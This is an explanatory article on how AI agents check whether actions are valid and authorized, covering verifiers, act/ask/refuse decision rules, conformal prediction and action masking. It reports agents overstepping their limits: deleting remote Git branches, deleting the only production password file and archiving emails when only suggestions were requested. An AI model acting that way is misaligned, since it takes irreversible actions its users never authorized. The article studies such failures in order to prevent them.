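# Training agents to check whether an action is permitted before committing to it

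## What it means for an action to be permitted

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as moving a piece on a board, running a command on a computer or sending an email. An action may not be permitted because it breaks the rules of a game, because it asks a program for something the program cannot do, or because it works but goes beyond what the person who set the task agreed to. Researchers and engineers have built various mechanisms to check whether an action is permitted before it takes effect. Which mechanism fits depends largely on who knows the rule and whether a computer can apply it. Part of the problem is old, and researchers in AI planning, who study how to compute a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, call it "action applicability", as Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues note in *AutoHarness* (2026). The question of what a person has agreed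 to became urgent once language models began to operate real computers on people's behalf.

### The agent loop

An agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, proposes an action, and commits the action by passing it to the environment to take effect. The state is everything that affects what can happen next, such as the position on a chessboard or the files, programs and network connections of a computer.

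Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The usual formal description of the agent's task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

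In an agent built on a language model, the model is the policy, and most actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, run a command or query a web service. The model only produces text, so separate software, called the harness, has to carry out these requests. *SkVM* (2026) places the harness between the model and the operating environment, where it registers the tools, dispatches the calls and controls how much of the conversation the model receives. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) adds failure handling to these functions. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the word has no single agreed definition, though writers mostly agree that the model supplies the reasoning and the harness supplies the tools and constraints. This arrangement is useful for permission checks because there is a gap between when the model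 writes a tool call and when the harness runs it.

### An illegal move, a missing flag and a deleted branch

A permitted action must be both valid and authorized. An action is valid if the environment can carry it out in its current state; in games, such an action is usually called legal. It is authorized if the agent's principal (the person or organization the agent acts for) has allowed it.

An agent playing chess makes an illegal move if it tries to move a bishop through one of its own pawns. The rules are public and complete, and a program can apply them to the position on the board if it also records a few facts about the past, such as whether the king has already moved and so lost the right to castle. The consequences of an illegal move depend on the setting. Under *Article 7* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a human player completes an illegal move only by pressing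 the clock, so that is the moment of commitment. Once the move is completed, the arbiter restores the earlier position and gives the opponent two extra minutes. A second completed illegal move normally loses the game.

Language models are penalized for illegal moves on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where they play one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess harness that gives the model the position and the move history but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the harness tells the model only that the move is invalid. The model gets three retries, and a fourth failure forfeits the game. In poker on the same platform, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check, or a fold if the model is facing a bet. The benchmark in *LLM CHESS* (2025) gives the model more information. Its error message includes the illegal move and the position,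 and the model can ask for the legal moves before it chooses. Lou and colleagues report that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small Google model, in a Game Arena chess competition.

An agent might run `grep --fuzzy`. The program `grep` searches files for text, and its standard version has no `--fuzzy` flag (a flag is an option that changes what a command does). The installed copy of the program determines which flags are valid, and a flag may exist in one version but not another. A checker can work out the answer from the state of the machine, but less cleanly than in chess. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a checker that collects each tool's flags from its help text and manual page. Those pages describe the valid flags imperfectly, and the checker collected no flags for about 9% of the 482 tools in the study. A violation usually does little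 harm, because the program prints an error that the agent can read and act on. Sometimes, though, a wrong command runs without an error and does something the agent didn't intend.

The branch deletion comes from an internal incident log at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of source code, lets programmers keep separate lines of work called branches. Some branches are on the programmer's own machine and others are on a shared server, and Git does not synchronize the two automatically. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select which ones to delete, and issued the delete command.

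Every step the agent took was valid. Git's *Remote Branches*, a chapter of the official handbook, teaches the command it used, and the only visible result is a line reporting the branch as deleted. The agent broke a rule that the user had in mind but hadn't stated, perhaps that the request covered only the local copies. Anthropic describes the action as irreversible, but the Git handbook explains that the command removes only a pointer and that the server generally keeps the underlying data for a while, so recovery is often easy. Someone still has to notice the mistake before that data is gone, and the success message gives no one a reason to check.

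### Why the branches are the hardest case

Two users with identical repositories might type the same four-word request to delete branches, one meaning only the branches on her laptop and the other meaning those on the server as well. Only the second user has authorized a command that deletes the server branches. A program that checks only the repository's state and the command can't judge both cases correctly. It also needs evidence of what the user wants, and most of that evidence is ordinary language, such as the request itself, earlier messages, or a note in the project about who owns what.

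Conventional software avoids this difficulty by fixing authority in advance. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives each user a role, and the role determines which operations the system accepts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with agents, which receive their authority through ambiguous, context-dependent instructions. Access control does not help much when an agent works with the user's own credentials, because the server will accept from the agent whatever it would accept from the user. Zhang and colleagues write that an agent's ability to delete files does not amount to permission to delete them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) makes the same distinction between what an agent can do and what it should currently be allowed to do, and adds that even legitimate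 access to a resource is not enough to establish that an action is permitted.

Organizations have long dealt with this gap among their human staff. An employee may have both the skill and the formal clearance to do something and still hold back, because the action needs a second approval or would breach a professional duty. Shajari argues that supervision, professional norms and the prospect of losing one's job reinforce that restraint, and that an agent does not respond to them as an employee does. Some of these controls can be built into software (separation of duties can become a required independent approval), but the judgment that an exceptional situation calls for caution has no straightforward equivalent.

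Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give the overstep a formal definition. The scope of a task is the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or by implication. An operation op is then overeager when

op ∉ scope, and op either changes the environment or reads sensitive data.

The condition on reading excludes harmless reads, so opening an unrelated readme file does not count, but opening a folder of login keys does. Scope is the difficult term, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a directory containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four coding agents deleted the password file. They also removed the rubbish, so they would have passed a test that checked only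 whether the task was completed.

An agent can also overstep without causing damage. Zhang and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives several threads and deletes a few promotions before returning its suggestions. Emily loses nothing she needed, but the agent overstepped because she had asked only for suggestions and had kept the decision for herself.

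Anthropic distinguishes two causes of such outcomes. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared branch is its own. Anthropic counts the branch deletion as overeager because the agent misinterpreted the instruction and took initiative that the user had not intended. Clearly labeling who owns each branch would probably prevent honest mistakes about ownership but do little about overeagerness. A check that blocks the deletion works against both.

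### The validity function

When a rule depends only on the state and the action, the validity function expresses it:

ν(s, a) = 1 if action a is valid in state s, and 0 otherwise.

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) compute ν from a symbolic summary of the state, a list of facts such as "has five wood" or "on a staircase". Descending is valid when the agent stands on a staircase, and opening a door is valid when a closed door is next to it. A program can check these conditions against the list, so the agent need not learn by repeated failure that descending requires stairs. If the agent attempts an invalid action, the environment may do nothing, penalize the agent or block the move.

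Their definition also requires the action to be safe, so walking into lava has a ν of 0 even if the game allows it. A narrower reading, in which ν records only whether the environment can carry out the action, has the advantage that safety limits can be handled separately with their own methods. Under either reading, ν does not measure how good an action is, so a chess move that gives away the queen is as valid as the best move.

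For the bishop move, ν(s, a) = 0, and ordinary code can compute this. Lou and colleagues had a language model write such code in a function named `is_legal_action`. For `grep --fuzzy`, ν(s, a) is also 0, but a checker that relies on help text can only estimate it. For the deletion of the remote branches, ν(s, a) = 1, but this doesn't show whether the user authorized the deletion. Conversely, a user may explicitly ask for `grep --fuzzy`, which authorizes the command but doesn't make it work.

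### False positives and false negatives

A verifier is a program or model that judges a proposed action before the agent commits it. A false positive is a false alarm, in which the verifier blocks a permitted action. A false negative is a miss, in which it lets a forbidden action through. The two error rates are

false-positive rate = permitted actions blocked ÷ all permitted actions judged,

false-negative rate = forbidden actions let through ÷ all forbidden actions judged.

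Many papers report recall instead of the false-negative rate. Recall is the share of forbidden actions that the verifier catches, so it equals one minus the false-negative rate.

Althoubi gives an example of a false positive. The `grep` flag `--colour` is a valid British spelling of `--color`, but a program that extracts flags from help text may miss it, and a naive check would then reject a working command. In the branch example, a verifier produces a false negative if it treats "clean up" as consent to delete branches from the server, and a false positive if it stops the agent from deleting local branches that the user clearly wanted deleted.

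The false-alarm rate is a share of permitted actions and the miss rate is a share of forbidden ones, which matters because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are forbidden, and the verifier's false-alarm and miss rates are both 5%. It will block about 50 of the 990 permitted actions and catch nine or ten of the forbidden ones, so more than four in five of its alarms are false. Lowering one rate usually raises the other. Althoubi observes that a verifier that refuses everything never misses a forbidden action but is useless. He prefers to accept some false alarms, from which an agent can recover, in exchange for preventing damage that nobody would detect. This is sensible when an alarm only makes the agent retry once, but less obviously right when every alarm interrupts a person.

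### Where a check can sit

A check can come before the agent chooses an action. The standard method is an action mask, a list computed for each state that gives every invalid action zero probability. Lou and colleagues describe a similar method in which code generates a set of legal moves and the language model ranks them. Both methods need a set of actions small enough to list. A chess position typically offers a few dozen legal moves, but nobody can list every shell command or every email an agent might write.

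Open-ended actions are most naturally checked after the agent proposes them and before it commits to them. The agent can propose any action, and a verifier judges it. The verifier is a gate if its rejection stops the action from running. In the main design that Lou and colleagues tested, the model proposes a move, `is_legal_action` tests it, and after a failure the harness asks again with a warning in the prompt. Anthropic uses a second language model at the same point to compare riskier tool calls with what the user asked for, while routine actions skip that check. An environment that rejects bad actions can also serve as a makeshift gate, as long as a rejection changes nothing and carries little penalty. That condition can quickly fail when attempts are limited, as in Game Arena, which allows four.

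The model can also do the check itself. Game Arena withholds the list of legal moves so that the model has to work out which moves are legal, and Zabounidis and colleagues train a network to predict ν alongside its policy, for use where no exact mask is available. A coding agent without a gate depends on its own reading of the request to stay within scope. But this check is not independent of the original choice, so a model that misread "branches" when it chose the action may well misread it again when it checks.

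Finally, the agent or its harness can ask a person. In the branch case, the question goes directly to someone who knows the rule. Claude Code asks for approval by default before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and that, over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. We can't tell from the acceptance rate alone how much attention has slipped, because most of the proposed actions may have been fine.

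## Deciding whether to act, ask or refuse

An agent that is unsure whether an action is permitted can take it anyway, run a check first, or not take it. The check may be a program, a second model or a question to the person who set the task. The best choice depends on how likely the action is to be permitted and how serious a mistake would be. Decision theory offers a way to combine these two factors. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) traces this approach to Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on when a program should act and when it should involve its user.

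### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the action is permitted, G the gain from taking it if it is, and L the loss from taking it if it is not. Let c be the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. The expected values are

act: pG − (1 − p)L

check: pG − c

refuse: 0

An agent that checks always pays c, but it then acts only if the action is permitted, so the possible loss L disappears. Checking beats refusing when pG is greater than c, and it beats acting when (1 − p)L is greater than c. It is therefore the best choice when

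c/G < p < 1 − c/L.

Suppose that taking a permitted action gains G = 10, taking a forbidden one loses L, and checking first subtracts c = 1. Let p be the probability that the action is permitted. If the action would delete the only copy of something valuable, L might be 1,000, and the agent should check whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.999. If the action would move a file to a trash folder, L might be 5, and the agent should check whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.8.

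| p | Act, L = 1,000 | Act, L = 5 | Check | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −949.5 | −4.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −495 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −40.5 | 9.25 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 0.9995 | 9.5 | 9.99 | 9.0 | 0 |

An agent that is 95% sure should move the file to the trash without asking, but should not delete the only copy without asking.

If no check is available, the agent should act when p exceeds L/(G + L). *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this threshold to tool calls. A perfect check is worth the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L, because that is what the agent expects to lose by going with its best guess. *Value of Information* (2026) generalizes this to questions with many possible answers. For each question, the agent estimates how much the answer would improve its decision on average, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or commits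 to the best action it has if no result is above zero.

Some questions are not worth asking, however unsure the agent is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no positive information value if its answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its actions. An agent asked to do something harmful that no user could authorize should therefore refuse without asking, since a "yes" would not make the action acceptable. It also helps to distinguish requests for missing facts from requests for permission, as Pochampally (2026) does in *DelegationBench*. "Which of the two reports do you mean?" is a request for a fact, while "May I permanently delete this file?" is a request for permission, which an agent may need even when it knows every fact.

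### When the check itself makes mistakes

Real checks are fallible. Suppose a verifier has false-positive rate α and false-negative rate β. An agent that follows its verdict can expect

p(1 − α)G − (1 − p)βL − c.

Subtracting the value of acting without a check shows that checking is better when

(1 − p)(1 − β)L > pαG + c.

The left side is the loss that the verifier prevents. The right side is the gain that it blocks by mistake, plus its cost.

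Althoubi's shell-command checker catches 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejects 10.0% of valid ones, so β is 0.042 and α is 0.10. It typically takes under three milliseconds, so c is close to zero. With G = 10 and L = 5, following its verdict is better than running commands unchecked only when p is below about 0.83. A competent agent probably writes valid commands more often than that, so the checker would do more harm than good if every false alarm meant abandoning the task. In practice, the agent can usually rephrase the command and lose far less than G. Two parts of the checker, which test a command's syntax and whether the program exists, catch only half of the errors, but they raise no false alarms and take almost no time, so they are worth running at any p below 1.

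When the stakes are high, a verifier's approval may not be enough to justify acting. Suppose a verifier with the same error rates guarded an action with L = 1,000. If half of the proposed actions were forbidden, about 4.5% of those it passed would still be forbidden, so acting on its approval would carry an expected loss of about 45 and an expected gain of less than 10. The agent would do better to refuse whenever p was below about 0.82, even if the verifier approved. A perfect check with the same negligible overhead would be worth using at almost any p.

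### Why reversibility matters more than confidence

When L is large, becoming more confident helps little. At p = 0.98 and L = 1,000, acting carries an expected loss of 20. Evidence that raises p to 0.99 halves this to 10, which still cancels the whole gain from acting. If the agent instead finds a version of the action that the user can undo, so that L falls to 5, the expected loss drops to 0.1 at the same p. It also takes thousands of similar cases to distinguish a p of 0.99 from 0.999, whereas the agent can often tell from the command whether a deletion is permanent.

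Pochampally gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably take this request to cover moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but it should ask before permanently deleting the same thumbnail. His benchmark has 156 scenarios, including matched pairs meant to differ in only one feature. Across ten models, making an action irreversible reduced the share of trials in which the model chose to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs that varied reversibility or stakes also changed something else.

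As with the deleted branches, an undo option helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. In the experiments of *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the agent answers questions and a simulated user can judge the answer against what they meant, so a wrong guess may require little more than another exchange. But *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that an agent's critical actions are often irreversible, and that a later apology or correction does not repair them.

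### Agents rewarded only for finishing

In reinforcement learning, L is the reward the agent loses by taking a forbidden action. If the reward depends only on whether the task is finished, the agent loses nothing for an unauthorized action unless it also makes the task fail. Asking a question, however, usually takes up a turn. If L is less than c, the upper limit 1 − c/L is negative and checking is never better than acting, whatever the value of p. An agent trained this way treats mistakes as minor even when they are serious for the user.

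In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to serve simulated retail customers, with a reward that depended only on the final state of the shop's database. They then replaced some of the customers' sentences with a marker for inaudible speech. When the missing sentence was the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training on conversations with no missing sentences, the same model went ahead 78% of the time, because it had learned that the confirmation did not affect its reward.

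Changing what the reward measures can help. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) studies agents that gather evidence before committing to an answer, and has them list the answers they still consider possible. A reward based on outcomes gives full reward to a lucky guess. The alternative reward compares the agent's action with its list, which teaches it to keep gathering evidence while several answers remain possible. One drawback is that, on one set of tasks, the trained agent still listed several answers on 46% of the turns where it already had enough evidence.

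Deployed models also seem to ask less often than they judge they should. Pochampally first showed models a proposed action and had them choose whether to act, ask or refuse, then gave them 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models asked less often when doing the task, although they could always ask. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Training that rewards completion may explain the drop, but the experiment can't confirm this because the two settings also differed in response format and in whether the model saw a proposed action.

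### Estimating p

The rule needs a value for p, which an agent cannot measure directly. The simplest method is to have the model state it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model rates how uncertain it is about the request before each action, from 0 (the request settles every detail) to 1 (critical details are missing). A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they did not state. The model must ask if its rating is at or above a set threshold.

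Such a number may not match how often the model is wrong, and answers of this kind can depend heavily on wording. When Pochampally put the same decisions to models in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by as much as 52.5 points for one model but only 4.2 for another. Three models he tested with an explicit written policy applied it with 97.3% to 100% accuracy. Models therefore have much more difficulty judging what an ambiguous request allows than following a stated rule.

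### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee about how often the right answer is among those a system keeps. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot controlled by a language model should ask a person. In the paper's main example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

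The system works as follows.

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collect a calibration set of N example situations (they used 400) and label the correct option in each. For every example they compute 1 minus the score that the model gave to the correct option. A high value means that the model had little confidence in the right answer.
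3. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε, sort the N values from low to high, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, this is the 341st value. Call it q.
4. In a new situation, the system keeps every option whose score is at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set.
5. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

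Suppose q is 0.8, so an option needs a score of at least 0.2 to stay in the set. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.93 and 0.04, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

The prediction set is guaranteed to contain the correct option with probability at least 1 − ε. If the person always picks the correct option when it is there, the robot completes at least that share of its tasks. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so Ren and colleagues tightened the threshold slightly to make the guarantee hold with 99% confidence for the one calibration set they had. The guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, it asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM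 2 and in 86% with the weaker GPT-3.5.

When a task has several steps, each situation depends on what the robot did before, which breaks the assumption that examples are independent. So Ren and colleagues treated a whole sequence of steps as one example and gave it the lowest score that any correct step received. In 50 trials with a target of 75%, a real robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help on 58% of steps. A simpler method with the same planning success asked for help on 72% of steps, and a robot that never asked completed 38% of the tasks. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced human help by 10% to 24%.

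The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so a new user, tool or type of task can invalidate it. The person must also answer correctly, the text given to the model must describe everything relevant, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses.

Even when it holds, the guarantee covers the average over all situations, not the cases in which the robot acts alone. In the kitchen experiment, the robot acted alone about a third of the time. If all the failures fell in those cases, a 15% overall failure rate would mean that the robot failed in almost half of them. Conformal prediction also counts every failure equally, whether the robot puts a block on the wrong side of a bowl or puts metal in a microwave. An operator could set a much smaller ε for dangerous actions, but the size of the calibration set limits how small it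 can be. With 400 examples, any ε below about 0.0025 makes the robot ask every time, and an ε of 0.001 requires at least 999 examples. For the most harmful actions, it is therefore often more practical to have the robot always ask, regardless of the score.

### Training agents when to ask

Since 2025 several groups have trained language-model agents to decide for themselves whether to act, ask or refuse. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with rewards based on the timing and content of the agent's questions, and has a second language model score their quality.

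Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure directly what a question is worth. Their example is an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user without helping the agent choose, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could settle the matter. During training, the system stops at a point in a conversation and runs it forward several times. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The value of question z after conversation h is the difference in average score,

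g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h),

where Q is the expected score after asking and V the expected score from carrying on. A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this difference, and the same runs train the agent to use the answers. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, provided that value is above zero.

This avoids estimating p, G and L separately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the method had the highest average score in all ten test settings, though in some its lead was under a point. On a travel-planning task it reached 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best competing method and 26.7% for the untrained model. On a test of whether a request is too vague to carry out, it reached 84.0% against 77.5%. Huang and colleagues also found that the value of a question changes as the agent improves. When they stopped updating the controller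 partway through, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points. All the users were simulated, and a real conversation can't be rewound to try both options. The method also relies on the benchmark's score to define success, so if that score ignores unauthorized actions, asking for permission will appear to have no value.

Making an agent ask more often is not enough to improve its results. When Bao and colleagues told their agent that customers' replies might be incomplete, it asked five times as often after a sentence was lost, but its success rate barely changed. A bonus for asking did not help either, and more than a third of one version's bonuses went to routine opening questions. Results improved when the agent kept a written record of what the task needed and what was still missing, and training compared attempts that had reached a point where this record was the same. Training could then credit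 the turn in which the agent asked for a missing date, whereas the standard method credits every turn in a conversation equally. Success with hard-to-hear customers on a booking benchmark rose from 72.0% to 76.8%.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, leave the agent unchanged and train a separate four-billion-parameter model to review each action it proposes. The reviewer takes as input the task, the earlier steps and any notes on the user's preferences, and outputs a decision to execute, ask or refuse. Its data is 9,203 labeled steps from agents working on nine real business applications and from existing benchmarks. Two language models labeled the steps, and the researchers settled disagreements.

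| Reviewer | Accuracy | Asked when it should execute | Executed when it should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| Same model before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

Safety Sentry has this lead partly because it learned the labeling scheme in training, while the untrained models had to infer it from a prompt. On an email service that Chen and colleagues kept out of training, Safety Sentry was 85.4% accurate (compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7) and asked unnecessarily 16.5% of the time.

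An operator can make Safety Sentry more or less cautious without retraining it by changing a threshold τ. If the model does not refuse, it executes only when the probability of "execute", divided by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask", is at least τ. Chen and colleagues found that the sum of the two error rates was lowest at τ = 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. But minimizing the sum treats an unnecessary question as equal in harm to an unauthorized action. If the model's probability were an accurate estimate of p, the basic rule would set τ at 1 − c/L, and 0.78 would be right only if a mistake were about four and a half times as bad as a question. For a password manager, a mistake is surely much worse than that, so an operator should probably choose a higher τ.

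### The objection that people stop reading

A common objection to having agents ask is that people who receive too many questions stop reading them. Chen and colleagues warn that routine interruptions train users to approve even the most consequential alerts without scrutiny. Research on alarms and automation has long raised the same concern. Section 1 mentioned signs of this among users of coding agents, and the section on permission gates covers the measurements.

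In the formula for a fallible verifier, a tired person has a high β. Suppose G = 10, L = 1,000 and c = 1, and the person never rejects a permitted action. If they miss 5% of forbidden actions, asking is the best choice when p is between 0.85 and 0.999. If they miss half, the range shrinks to between 0.982 and 0.998, and below it the agent should refuse even though someone is available to approve. An unnecessary question takes the person a few seconds to answer and may also make them less careful with the next one.

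This is a good argument against asking about everything, but a weak one for letting agents act freely when a mistake would be severe. It supports asking only about actions with a large L, making other actions reversible, and having agents look for answers themselves before they interrupt anyone. Timing matters too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming everything at the end.

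The problem grows when one person supervises several agents. Wang and colleagues model agents that can search for missing information, continue with other work or ask a person who is only sometimes available. The model assigns separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time it takes to answer, and for delays. They prove that no policy based on each agent's situation alone is optimal, because each question can hold up the others. Their policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another, and in 864 simulated cases it cut the total penalty by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so these reductions come from better use of the person's time and don't include any benefit from keeping them attentive.

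## Masking forbidden actions when the rules are known

When a program can work out exactly which actions are valid, an action mask can rule out the invalid ones before the agent chooses, so the agent doesn't need to estimate the probability that an action is valid or ask anyone. In large games, an action chosen at random from the full list would nearly always be invalid. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of the video game Dota 2, where the list has 1,837,080 actions and buying an item is invalid without enough gold.

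### From scores to probabilities

A policy network takes in the state and outputs a score, called a logit, for every action. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_a is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all actions. Because exp is always positive, every action keeps some probability, however low its score. A mask removes the invalid actions from the numerator and the denominator, using the validity function ν:

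π_mask(a | s) = ν(s, a) exp(z_a) / Σ_j ν(s, j) exp(z_j).

Masking gives invalid actions a probability of zero and keeps the probabilities of the valid ones in the same proportions to each other. In practice, programmers usually replace each invalid logit with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, before applying softmax. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) points out that the list of actions then has the same length in every state, which suits graphics processors.

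Suppose four actions have equal scores. Softmax gives each a probability of 1/4. If the fourth is invalid, the mask changes the probabilities to 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

The mask also affects learning. A policy gradient method samples an action, observes the return G (the total reward that follows), and moves the logits in the direction of G times the gradient of log π(a | s). For softmax, the gradient is 1 − π(a | s) for the logit of the sampled action and −π(i | s) for the logit of any other action i. If the agent samples the first action and G = 1, the update direction is

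without a mask: (3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4)

with the mask: (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0).

The zero means the update does not adjust the invalid action's score. This causes both the main benefit and the main drawback of masking.

Action masking is also used outside games. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) applies it to job scheduling where jobs arrive at random and machines can fail. The paper notes that training lowers the probability of a valid action that has a bad outcome but gives an invalid action no gradient.

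### Why the masked gradient is still correct

The policy gradient theorem requires the policy to be a differentiable function of the network's parameters. Huang and Ontañón show that a masked policy meets this requirement by treating the mask as part of the policy rather than as something applied from outside. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is too, and the theorem applies to it.

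The update must use the masked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón use the term naive masking for sampling from the masked policy but computing the gradient from the unmasked one. Naive masking often scored well in their experiments, and it beat correct masking on the smallest map. But it changed the policy much more sharply at each update, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

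### Masks compared with penalties

The usual alternative to a mask is a penalty, which lets the agent try invalid actions but reduces its reward when it does. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned one point whenever a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. A game lasted at most 200 steps, and a score of 40 counted as solving the task.

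Each action had eight components, including the map square of the unit to command. Usually only two squares held a unit the agent could command, so a random choice was valid one time in 8 on a 4 × 4 map but only one time in 288 on a 24 × 24 map. The mask covered only this component and the attack target. The penalties were 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point. The table gives average scores over four training runs.

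| Map | With mask | Best penalty setting | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of training on every map. On the 10 × 10 map, agents trained with penalties took between 1.6% and 3.4% of training, and they never learned the task. Most of them did learn to avoid invalid units. On the two middle maps, agents trained with any penalty above zero chose almost no invalid units, but they also harvested almost nothing. A penalty of 1 point had this effect even on the smallest map, where the agents' average score was zero.

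Reboul and colleagues argue that penalties are a poor way to learn a rule because they mix two different signals. Whether an action is valid in a given state is deterministic, so the agent can learn it from one attempt and never needs to repeat a known violation. Rewards are noisy, so the agent has to average over many attempts to estimate them. A penalty adds information about validity to the reward, and the learning algorithm then averages over both as if both were noisy.

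### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

Zabounidis and colleagues identify another problem, which they call valid action suppression. An agent trained without a mask learns to avoid an action in states where it is invalid, and this avoidance carries over to states where the action is valid and necessary.

In one example, an agent must walk right along a corridor to a staircase at the far end and then descend. Descending is invalid everywhere else, so trying it there wastes a turn. Each update from the corridor makes "right" more likely and "descend" less likely. Because the network uses the same weights for every square, these updates also make "descend" less likely on the staircase before the agent has reached it. When the agent finally arrives, it almost never tries to descend.

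The theorem describes a policy with linear logits, z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a, where φ(s) is a list of features that the network extracts from state s and w_a is a list of weights for action a. Suppose that a is valid in a state s* that the agent has not visited, but invalid in every state it has visited. All n actions start with equal probability at s*. The theorem has two conditions.

1. *Dominance gap.* In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one by some positive margin: Q(s, a) ≤ max Q(s, b) − δ(s), where the maximum is over valid actions b. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in state s and following the policy afterwards.
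2. *Feature alignment.* φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] > 0, where the average E is over visited states and c(s) = π(a | s) |A(s, a)|. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better a is than the policy's average action in s. Roughly, the network must represent the staircase as somewhat similar to the corridor.

Each update then lowers the logit of a at s* by κ = η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)], where η is the learning rate. If K is the sum of these reductions, then

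π(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n.

If we set the starting logits to zero, the logit of a has fallen to −K, so the numerator of its softmax probability is exp(−K). The changes to the logits at s* sum to zero because the advantages in each state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero. Since exp is convex, the denominator is therefore at least its starting value of n, and the probability of a is at most exp(−K)/n.

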